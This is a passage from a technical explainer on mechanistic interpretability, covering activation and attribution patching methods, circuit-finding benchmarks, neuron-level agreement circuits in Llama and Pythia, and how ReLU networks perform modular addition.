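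The greater-than circuit gives a more detailed picture of an MLP. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They subtracted the total probability of invalid end years from that of valid ones, and the difference averaged about 82%. In their corrupted prompts, the start year ended in 01, which rules out almost no end years.

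Path patching showed that attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the final position, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the logits of later years. This circuit achieved 89.5% of the full model's score. Patching the direct path from each of the 3,072 hidden neurons in layer 10's MLP to the output showed that only a few had a noticeable effect. Each of the ten strongest favoured its own set of end years, depending on the start year. None performed the comparison alone, but their summed contributions roughly did.

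### Patching a direction that the output ignores

A feature may lie along a direction that mixes several neurons, so researchers also patch single directions. For a direction v of length 1, they replace h with

h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

where h′ is the hidden vector from the other prompt. This copies the component along v and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how such a patch can mislead.

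The problem arises because W_out maps many hidden directions to zero. In GPT-2 small, it maps 3,072 hidden neurons to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the MLP's output. Activations along these directions may still differ between the two prompts.

Suppose two neurons, h1 and h2, are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is y = h1 − h2. The output is 0 on both prompts. It depends only on the component along (1, −1), which is 0 on both prompts, and not on the component along (1, 1), where the prompts differ. The direction (1, 0) is an equal mix of the two. Patching the clean value along (1, 0) into the corrupted run gives the hidden vector (1, 0) and the output 1. The patch thus activates a normally inactive path, using a difference between the prompts that normally has no effect on the output.

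Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the MLP of GPT-2 small's layer 8. Patching along a direction they had optimised for the IOI task shifted the logit difference by nearly half the desired amount, although patching the whole hidden layer had little effect. When they removed the part of the direction that W_out ignores, most of the effect disappeared. The same check works on the two-neuron example, where removing the ignored part of (1, 0) leaves a multiple of (1, −1), and patching along that direction has no effect.

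In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the proposed check may reject good explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The two-neuron example supports part of each position. The direction (1, 0) is the neuron h1, which does raise the output, while h2 cancels that increase. But h1 doesn't make the output differ between the two prompts, because the output is the same for both. A successful patch shows what an activation can do in the patched state, but finding out what it does in normal runs also requires checking that the path is active in those runs.

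### How the methods rank

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common benchmark for circuit-finding methods, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers four language models and tasks including IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method supplies circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, and the benchmark plots their faithfulness against their size. It then computes two scores:

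- CPR is the area under this curve, and higher is better.
- CMD is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best.

CMD measures how closely the circuits match the model's behaviour. CPR also gives higher scores to circuits that favour the correct answer more strongly than the model does. The table gives CMD for exact patching of single edges and for EAP and EAP-IG, which use less compute to estimate the same effects from gradients. The next section explains these two methods.

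| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark, even beating exact patching, whose results it estimates. However, Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for exact patching because it is so slow. Exact patching also measures each edge alone, and the sum of these effects may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together.

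Later entries improved on these results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that averaging the scores of four methods gave the best CPR. Another team got especially good CMD scores by discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data.

By September 2026, the method in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranked first on the official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It trains a single ranking of components to work at every circuit size, and is related to the learned pruning masks covered later. A perfect imitation of the model would have a faithfulness of 1 at every size, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits exaggerate the model's preference several times over. The paper itself criticises CPR for this, and for giving most of its weight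 to large circuits.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared these circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, which scores sets of components together to capture joint effects. They summed 1 − CMD over 12 combinations of model and task, so perfect imitation of the model would score 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka attribution 1.0, although Matryoshka recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits. The better method therefore depends on whether one wants small circuits that perform the task or circuits that behave like the model.

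A small difference in faithfulness is a weak reason to prefer one circuit to another. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a pruning method. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduced the model's answers less well.

A circuit can also score well on average but fail to reproduce the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under mean ablation. The circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. In one test set, the model made only 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, so they barely affected the average. Restoring selected attention heads to the published circuit raised its agreement with the model on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and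 lowered its agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points.

These benchmarks mostly treat an entire MLP block as one node, so they are a weak test of how well a method finds individual neurons. Arora and colleagues added tests on MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, where their method again had the highest CPR. On the standard tests, they found that its ranking of components broadly agreed with those of weaker gradient methods on attention heads, and that the clear disagreements were about MLP blocks.

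## Attribution: estimating patching effects from gradients

Patching every hidden neuron of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time would take about a month, even at a single token position. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced a way to estimate all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimates are sometimes badly wrong, and most later work on the method tries to correct them.

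### A straight-line estimate of every patch

Take the corrupted run, and let m(h) be the metric as a function of one neuron's value h. Denoising changes h from h_corrupt to h_clean, so the true effect is m(h_clean) − m(h_corrupt). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve m(h) with its tangent at h_corrupt:

m(h_clean) − m(h_corrupt) ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupt) · ∂m/∂h

If the neuron's value is 0.5 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one, and the slope is 0.4, then the estimated effect is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. The estimate for noising uses the slope on the clean run and reverses the difference.

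The method is fast because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the slope for every activation in the network in one backward pass from m. The two forward passes supply h_clean and h_corrupt, and each neuron's score then takes one subtraction and one multiplication. Nanda estimated that exact patching of every attention head in GPT-2 XL, at each of 100 token positions, would take about 30,000 times as much computation. The saving is even larger for neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

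Because the estimate is linear, the score of an MLP layer is the sum of its neurons' scores. Scores from different layers can't be added this way, because part of an early neuron's effect passes through later neurons and would be counted twice.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) extends the method to edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge by multiplying the change in the first node's output by the gradient at the second node's input, then keeps the k edges whose scores have the largest magnitude. Scoring all 32,000 or so edges of GPT-2 small takes the same three passes per pair of prompts, whereas ACDC needs about one pass per edge.

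However, EAP can't use ACDC's metric, the KL divergence from the intact model's output. EAP takes gradients at the intact model, where this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

### When the slope is misleading

Suppose a neuron's value h is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later layer computes ReLU(h − 1). The output drops from 2 to 0 between the two prompts, so the true effect is 2. The slope at h = 3 is 1, which gives an estimate of 3 × 1 = 3. This is too large because it ignores the flat part of the curve below h = 1. The slope at h = 0 is 0, which gives an estimate of 0 even though the neuron does affect the output.

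The ReLU in this example belongs to a later layer. A neuron's own nonlinearity causes no such error if one measures the neuron after its activation function, so Kramár and colleagues measure it there. This choice doesn't affect exact patching, but it makes the metric closer to a linear function of the neuron's value.

Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces of the model, such as the output of one attention head, and poor for the whole residual stream, where a patch changes much more at once. He recommends using the scores to generate hypotheses and then testing these with more rigorous methods. Overestimates then do little harm, because patching the top-ranked neurons will reveal them, but a researcher may never test a neuron whose effect was underestimated.

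### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017 for scoring a network's inputs, uses the average slope between the two values instead of the slope at one end. Between h = 0 and h = 3, the slope of ReLU(h − 1) is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest. The average is 2/3, and 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is the exact change in the output. This always works for a single activation, because the average slope of a curve times the distance travelled equals the total change.

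In practice, one averages the slope over a few points. With five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), four of the slopes are 1, so the estimate is 2.4. Ten points give 2.1.

Moving each neuron along its own path would again require separate runs for every neuron, so practical methods move many activations together. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduces EAP-IG, which blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in five steps, from corrupted to clean, and averages the gradients over the five runs. As in EAP, it then multiplies the gradient by the total change in the first node's output. EAP-IG also works with the KL divergence, since the gradient is generally nonzero at a blended input.

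Unlike the single-neuron version, this shortcut is not exact, because a neuron's value may change slowly at first and quickly later as the blend moves steadily from corrupted to clean. For example, if h = 3α², where α is the clean prompt's share of the blend, then h exceeds 1 for only the last 42% of the steps. The average slope is therefore 0.42, which gives an estimate of 1.27 instead of 2. Arora and colleagues point out that an older method, conductance, avoids this error by multiplying each step's gradient by the neuron's change during that step.

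Moving all the neurons together also has an advantage. In the OR network from the previous section, noising either neuron alone doesn't change the output, and the gradient on the clean run is zero for both. If both neurons rise together from 0 to 1, each has a slope of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each scores 0.5. In the AND network, the slopes come in the opposite order and the scores are the same. The scores don't distinguish the two networks, but the method finds both neurons in each, which may be one reason EAP-IG beat exact edge patching on the MIB benchmark.

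Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes. EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's on several tasks and at least as faithful on the others, although exact patching sometimes did better than both. Circuits from both gradient methods shared most of their nodes with circuits found by causal interventions, even though the two methods differed in faithfulness. High overlap with a known circuit is therefore weak evidence that a new circuit is faithful.

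### Two ways to miss an important component

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of underestimates. The first is saturated attention. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to its queries or keys (the vectors that determine where it attends) have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. But a real patch may be large enough to move the attention elsewhere. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the model. This takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

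The second cause is cancellation. A neuron's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, can partly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. A linear estimate that exaggerates the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues run one additional backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting scores. When they block the layer that carries the indirect effect, the direct effect of 1.0 remains. In Pythia-12B, this greatly improved the ranking of three neurons that the basic method had badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, consistent with this explanation, but the third had no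 direct effect.

The combined method is called AtP*. Neither correction would help with ReLU(h − 1), where the problem is a flat region in an MLP. Kramár and colleagues therefore also estimate how much the ranking might have missed. They patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. They then calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component outside the top group. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so backup components could make the limit too low.

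### Freezing the nonlinear factor

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but change how the backward pass computes the slope. Their method treats parts of each nonlinear operation as constants, fixed at their values on the current input:

| Operation | What it computes | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | x divided by a measure of its size | Freeze the divisor |
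| SiLU or GELU | x times a factor between 0 and 1 | Freeze the factor |
| Attention | A weighted sum of value vectors | Freeze the weights |
| Product in a gated MLP | a times b | Give each factor half the gradient |

The forward pass is unchanged. The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its components layer by layer.

At x = 2, SiLU's sigmoid factor is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. Since SiLU(0) = 0, changing x from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1.76. The ordinary gradient at x = 2 is 1.09, because increasing x also increases the sigmoid, so the estimated drop is 2 × 1.09 = 2.18. Freezing the sigmoid at 0.88 gives an estimate of 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which matches the true drop exactly.

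This exactness depends on the zero baseline. If x changes from 1 to 2 instead, the true effect is 1.03. The frozen rule gives 0.88 and the ordinary gradient gives 1.09, which is closer. Freezing also doesn't change the estimate for ReLU(h − 1), because a ReLU's gradient already equals the factor one would freeze. At h = 3 the output is 2, but the rule still attributes 3 to h and −1 to the bias.

The half rule applies to products. If a = 3 and b = 4, their product is 12. The gradient with respect to a is 4, so a's score is 3 × 4 = 12. The gradient with respect to b is 3, so b's score is also 12, and the two scores sum to 24, twice the product. Halving each gradient reduces each score to 6, so the scores sum to 12.

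Without this rule, the error would compound in models with SwiGLU layers. Once the sigmoid is frozen, a SwiGLU neuron is a constant times the product of two linear functions of x, so doubling x multiplies its value by four. For any such function, the inputs times their gradients sum to twice the output. Arora and colleagues note that each gated MLP along a path would therefore double the path's score, which would multiply the score of a path through ten of them by 1,024.

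The equal split is a convention. Setting a to zero removes the whole product, so a's true patching effect is 12, but the rule assigns it 6. The scores add up to the output, but are less accurate as estimates of single patches. Because the attention weights are frozen, the scores also miss any effect a neuron has through changing where a head attends.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP against exact patching on the IOI task in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores correlated at 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. Gains were smaller for attention outputs. Each score covered a whole layer's output at one token position, so the test doesn't show how well RelP ranks individual neurons.

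### Agreement circuits made of neurons

Earlier comparisons suggested that neurons were poor units for circuits. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 learned features accounted for most of the model's subject-verb agreement, while accounting for half of it required about 1,500 neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier work put neurons at a disadvantage by using the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the hidden neurons, and by ranking them with integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models.

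They tested both explanations with the agreement templates in Llama 3.1 8B, building each circuit from the highest-scoring nodes. Switching to hidden neurons while still ranking with integrated gradients produced the 100-fold reduction mentioned in the first section, but circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were even smaller. Ranking the hidden neurons with RelP removed most of the remaining difference in size and produced the circuit of about 200 neurons. RelP also needed only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten.

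The figure of 200 counts the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. Attention heads are not nodes in these circuits, so they still run on the outputs of the ablated MLPs. The 200 nodes are a circuit for the MLPs' part in agreement, and they depend on the rest of the model to move information between words.

The advantage of hidden neurons over MLP outputs also appeared in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In Llama, it remained when Arora and colleagues ranked nodes without counterfactual prompts, using zero as the baseline. This matters because ordinary text rarely comes with a matching sentence that differs in only one respect. The difference in size arose partly because hidden neurons had more extreme scores, spread across the model's depth, whereas the top-scoring MLP outputs were mostly in the last two layers.

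Some neurons have plausible roles. For prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", a 500-node circuit included a neuron in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages. Late-layer neurons at the last word tended to encode whether the coming verb should be singular or plural. But many of the automatically generated descriptions had no obvious connection to grammar, such as one that mentions the word "intellectually".

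Arora and colleagues also scored the connections between neurons. They took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections on each prompt, and estimated each neuron's direct effect on the others by blocking gradients through the MLPs in between. They reached a faithfulness of over 80% by keeping about 100,000 connections, which is still far too many for a person to read.

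RelP's advantage seems to depend on the size of the nodes. On the MIB benchmark, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes, RelP and plain EAP both had an average CMD of 0.08 on Llama 3.1, where lower is better. RelP's results with neurons and its low compute requirements are therefore stronger arguments for it than its results on this benchmark.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues tested whether neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reveal intermediate steps of reasoning, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic researchers had earlier traced the same kind of reasoning in another model with transcoders, which a later section covers.

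This time the metric was the sum of the five highest logits. Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of that sum, except for 12 that were active on every dataset. For Dallas, 257 neurons remained. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

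They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4 and letting the rest of the model run as usual. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. We would expect this if the model first works out the state and then looks up its capital.

The evidence from the groups is suggestive, but the researchers picked the neurons by hand and chose a separate multiplier for each group. A multiplier of −4 also flips the sign of a neuron's activation and quadruples its size, which may never happen in normal use. A more controlled test scaled the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 to between zero and twice its normal value. On most of the 50 questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state. This shows that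 one neuron can have a large and fairly specific effect, but 234 of the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit are not in any of the six groups.

### Eighteen neurons in Pythia-1b

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, a 16-layer model with plain GELU MLPs. They used sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet", after which the verb must agree with "key" rather than the nearer "cabinet".

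They measured the circuit's necessity and sufficiency while leaving the rest of the model running normally. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappeared when they mean-ablated the circuit. For sufficiency, they replaced the circuit's activations with those from "The keys to the cabinet" and measured how far the preference moved towards the other verb form, as a share of the change from switching the whole sentence.

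RelP supplied most of the 21 candidate neurons, and the researchers added a few that they had found by another method. They then removed three neurons that made little difference. The final circuit has three stages:

1. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and stay near zero for singular nouns.
2. One attention head, in layer 13, carries the information to the position before the verb.
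3. Eight neurons at that position raise or lower the logits of singular and plural verbs.

The circuit was 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. Using the same head with all the MLP neurons in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, raised these scores to only 83% and 88%. The head alone scored 67% and 68%, so it accounts for much of the result.

All 18 neurons ranked in the top 35 under both RelP and integrated gradients, and the two methods shared 44 of their top 50. Most of the candidates came from RelP, so the RelP ranking is not independent evidence. The integrated gradients ranking is a better check, though it also depends on gradients. Attribution narrowed the search to a few dozen neurons, and interventions then determined which to keep.

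The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia, with 73% necessity and 82% sufficiency. But when Yao and colleagues put an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%. The neurons in the last stage may work only when the verb directly follows a noun.

Small circuits of this kind may result from long training. After 2,000 training steps, the model already chose the right verb for 99% of sentence pairs, but it took about 555 neurons at the subject to reach 50% on both measures. By the end of training, about 31 were enough. The most important attention head had also changed, although the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

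### Whether the chosen neurons cancel one another

A high faithfulness score can be misleading because ablating the rest of the model may change how the chosen neurons behave. Suppose that in the intact model, neuron A adds 6 to the logit difference and neuron C subtracts 2, for a total of 4. C also keeps a third neuron, B, below its ReLU threshold. If a circuit contains A and B but not C, ablating C may switch B on. If B then subtracts 2, the circuit gives the correct total of 4 and its faithfulness is perfect, even though it includes B, which is inactive in the intact model, and omits C, which subtracts the 2 there.

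Completeness would expose this mistake. With A and B ablated, C still subtracts 2, so the score is −0.5 instead of 0, assuming that ablating everything gives a logit difference of zero. But completeness is also based on a total, so if another neuron outside the circuit added 2, the score would return to 0 and the test would miss both omissions.

Arora and colleagues partly guard against this problem by scoring neurons in the intact model, where B is off on both prompts and would score zero. The danger is greater for methods that choose a circuit by optimising its performance under ablation, and a later section describes unfaithful circuits that pruning produced this way. We still can't tell from faithfulness and completeness whether the 200 neurons in Llama play the same roles in the intact model, so the objection remains unresolved for the agreement circuits. The steering experiments on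 state capitals avoid the problem because they don't ablate the other neurons, but they concern different circuits.

Yao and colleagues come closer to a direct test. Their two measures don't ablate the rest of the model, so such ablation can't explain the circuit's effects. They still found that the circuit's neurons partly cancel one another, with five of the eight neurons in the last stage working against the correct verb. Ablating all five in the otherwise intact model increased its preference for the correct verb by 24.7%, so this cancellation is part of how the model normally works.

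They also tested the neurons outside the circuit by replacing all the other MLP activations in the same layers and positions with values from randomly chosen sentences. The average preference for the correct verb was 3.68 when the other sentence's subject had the same grammatical number and 3.54 when it had the opposite number, compared with 3.48 in the intact model. The omitted neurons therefore have little combined influence on agreement. However, the test replaced them all together, so it could miss two groups with large but opposite effects.

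## Modular addition: a ReLU network explained neuron by neuron

The agreement experiments identify which neurons matter, but they don't give a formula for what those neurons compute together. Researchers have derived such a formula from the weights of a ReLU network for one small task, adding two numbers modulo p.

### The task and its Fourier solution

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because 10 + 3 ≡ 1 (mod 12). In the experiments, the modulus p is usually a prime such as 59 or 113, instead of 12. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to p − 1, and outputs a logit for each possible answer c.

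The task became a standard test because of grokking. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on part of a table of such sums can memorise that part quickly and then, much later, suddenly get the rest right. A network that does this must have learned a general rule, and researchers wanted to know which. The task is also easy to check, since p = 59 gives only 3,481 input pairs.

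Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons and modulus p = 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They found that it represents numbers as points on circles. Each circle has a whole-number frequency f, and the number a becomes the point (cos ka, sin ka), where k = 2πf/p. Frequency 1 places the numbers in order around the circle, as on a clock face, and frequency 12 puts consecutive numbers 12 steps apart. Rotating by the angle ka and then by kb gives the point for a + b. Adding p to a number rotates its point by a whole number of turns, which leaves it in the same place, so the addition is modulo p.

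The logit for answer c is roughly a weighted sum of cos(k(a + b − c)) over a few frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. A single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. For example, with p = 59 and frequency 12, an answer that is off by 5 still scores 0.99. At frequency 18 the same answer scores −0.99, so adding the two cosines rules it out.

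The network used five frequencies, and this formula explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, but removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

The evidence about the MLP was less direct. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Replacing all 433 neurons with their polynomials increased the loss by only 3%. But Nanda and colleagues fitted these polynomials to the neurons' outputs rather than deriving them from the weights, so they left open how a layer of ReLUs produces the products that the algorithm needs.

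### The clock and the pizza

The algorithm needs products because cos(k(a + b)) equals cos ka · cos kb − sin ka · sin kb. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the clock and note that attention can do the multiplication. They then trained transformers with p = 59 and constant attention weights. These networks add the two embeddings and pass the result to the MLP, so they are essentially ReLU MLPs. The networks learned a different algorithm, which the paper calls the pizza.

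The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint of the two points on the circle. Its horizontal coordinate is

½(cos ka + cos kb) = cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2)

and the vertical coordinate is the same with a sine in the last factor. The midpoint therefore gives half the required angle, and the MLP has to double it. The resulting logits are

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. If a and b are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is so close to the centre that its direction gives almost no signal. With frequency 12, inputs that differ by 27 give a factor of 0.03. With frequency 22, the same inputs give 0.98, so one frequency can give a strong signal where another gives a weak one.

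When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula 75%. They also trained networks with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention increased. These results apply to networks with circular embeddings, which made up only about a third of their one-layer transformers.

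They also gave an example of how an MLP could double an angle, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Two ReLUs can compute each absolute value. But the approximation is rough (at 22.5 degrees it gives 0.54 instead of 0.71), and the trained networks used something more complicated. According to Yip and colleagues, Zhong's group confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every input, which doesn't explain how the weights double the angle.

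### From a sum over neurons to an integral

Yip and colleagues explained the doubling in the same kind of network, with constant attention, p = 59 and 512 hidden neurons. Their main example gets every pair right and uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. They found four patterns in its weights:

1. Each neuron has one dominant frequency. For most neurons, it explains over 96% of the variance in the pre-activation, which is proportional to cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ). The phase φ differs between neurons.
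2. The neuron's output weights nearly always have the same dominant frequency. Its weight to answer c is proportional to cos(kc + ψ), with an output phase ψ.
3. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, so ψ ≈ 2φ. For frequency 12, this relation has an R² above 0.99.
4. The phases of the neurons at each frequency are spread around the whole circle.

Leaving aside the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is the same for every neuron at a given frequency, these neurons together add the following to the logit for c:

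Σ w_i · ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ_i)] · cos(kc + 2φ_i)

Here w_i reflects the size of neuron i's weights. This sum has the form of a numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron is a rectangle of width w_i, and its height is the value of the curve at φ_i. With many neurons, the sum approaches a multiple of

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

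where φ runs from −π to π.

To derive this, let θ = k(a + b)/2 + φ and D = k(a + b − c), so that kc + 2φ = 2θ − D. The integral covers a full period, so shifting its limits makes no difference. The ReLU is zero except when θ is between −π/2 and π/2, which leaves

∫ cos θ · cos(2θ − D) dθ = cos D · ∫ cos θ · cos 2θ dθ + sin D · ∫ cos θ · sin 2θ dθ

The last integral is zero because its positive and negative halves cancel. In the other, cos θ · cos 2θ = ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), which integrates to ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3.

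A negative cos(k(a − b)/2) flips the sign inside the ReLU. This has the same effect as adding π to every φ, which adds 2π to 2φ and so leaves the integral unchanged. The result depends only on the size of this factor, so the pizza formula contains its absolute value.

Five neurons with evenly spaced phases already come close. For the correct answer, D = 0, and if one neuron has θ = 0, the heights are:

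| θ | ReLU(cos θ) | cos 2θ | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 72° | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 216° | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.25 |

The heights sum to 0.5, and multiplying by the width, 2π/5, gives 0.63. The exact integral is 0.67. Two of the five neurons lower the correct logit, and no single neuron doubles the angle. Ablating neurons one at a time would show that some help and some hurt on a given input, but would not reveal that their sum approximates an integral.

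In the trained network, neighbouring phases at frequency 12 are 0.054 radians apart on average, which corresponds to about 116 neurons around the circle. The gaps have a standard deviation of 0.049, so they are almost as uneven as gaps between random points.

### Compact proofs

When Yip and colleagues ran all the inputs, the approximation's actual error was small, between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size. But this check requires no understanding of how the MLP works, so the team also used a stricter standard from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024).

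The idea is to measure understanding by how much computation a proof takes. Running a small network on every input always proves what it does. An explanation is useful if it allows a proof that takes less computation but still guarantees something about what the network does. Gross and colleagues had applied this idea to small transformers without MLPs, trained to find the largest of several numbers.

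Running every input pair through the hidden layer means computing about 1.8 million neuron values, but the integral allows a proof that uses each neuron's phases and weights only once. The curve's slope stays between −2 and 2 for all a, b and c, so at a distance x from the point where a neuron samples the curve, the rectangle's height is off by at most 2x. Adding up these maximum errors over all the rectangles, plus a term for neurons whose output phase isn't exactly 2φ, bounds the total error for every input.

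| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved limit | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

An error limit of 1 would be worthless, because approximating the integral by zero already gives an error of 1. The proved limits are below 1, but they are 11 to 16 times the actual errors, mainly because the proof ignores how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. Yip and colleagues conclude that they don't fully understand the numerical integration.

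The proof also covers less than the whole MLP. It uses the identity ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2 and bounds the error only for the absolute-value part, since the x/2 part is linear and integrates to zero. For the whole ReLU, the best bound from the same method beat the trivial one at only three of the four frequencies. The proof also omits the biases, the path around the MLP and each neuron's weaker frequencies, so it doesn't establish that the network answers correctly.

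Yip and colleagues then trained 150 more transformers with different random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, the input and output frequencies matched in every neuron, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons failed to match. Of the 100, 78 also had doubled phases with an R² above 0.9 at every frequency. About half of the networks therefore showed the full pattern clearly, and many of the others showed it approximately.

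### What the weaker frequencies do

The account does not fully explain why the clock formula fitted the main network's logits better than the pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, even though a network with constant attention should have pizza logits. When Yip and colleagues kept only the absolute-value part of each ReLU, the pizza formula fitted better, at 0.99 against 0.85.

They traced the difference to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, which is twice the main one and has a phase of about 2φ + π. Treated separately, it adds a multiple of −cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)) to the logits. When a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1, so this term raises the correct answer's logit where the main term disappears.

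Zhong and colleagues had already noticed these extra circles but thought they contributed little, because the main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy. The two findings are compatible, since the network can nearly always find the right answer without the second frequency, which mostly increases its margin on difficult pairs.

In the real network, both frequencies pass through the same ReLU. Yip and colleagues show that the output is still a multiple of cos(k(a + b − c)), but they have no simple formula for the multiplier.

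### The same network with squares

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, avoided most of these difficulties by replacing the ReLU with a square. He wrote down weights that solve the task and proved why they work. Each neuron computes

(cos α + cos β)², where α = ka + φ_a and β = kb + φ_b

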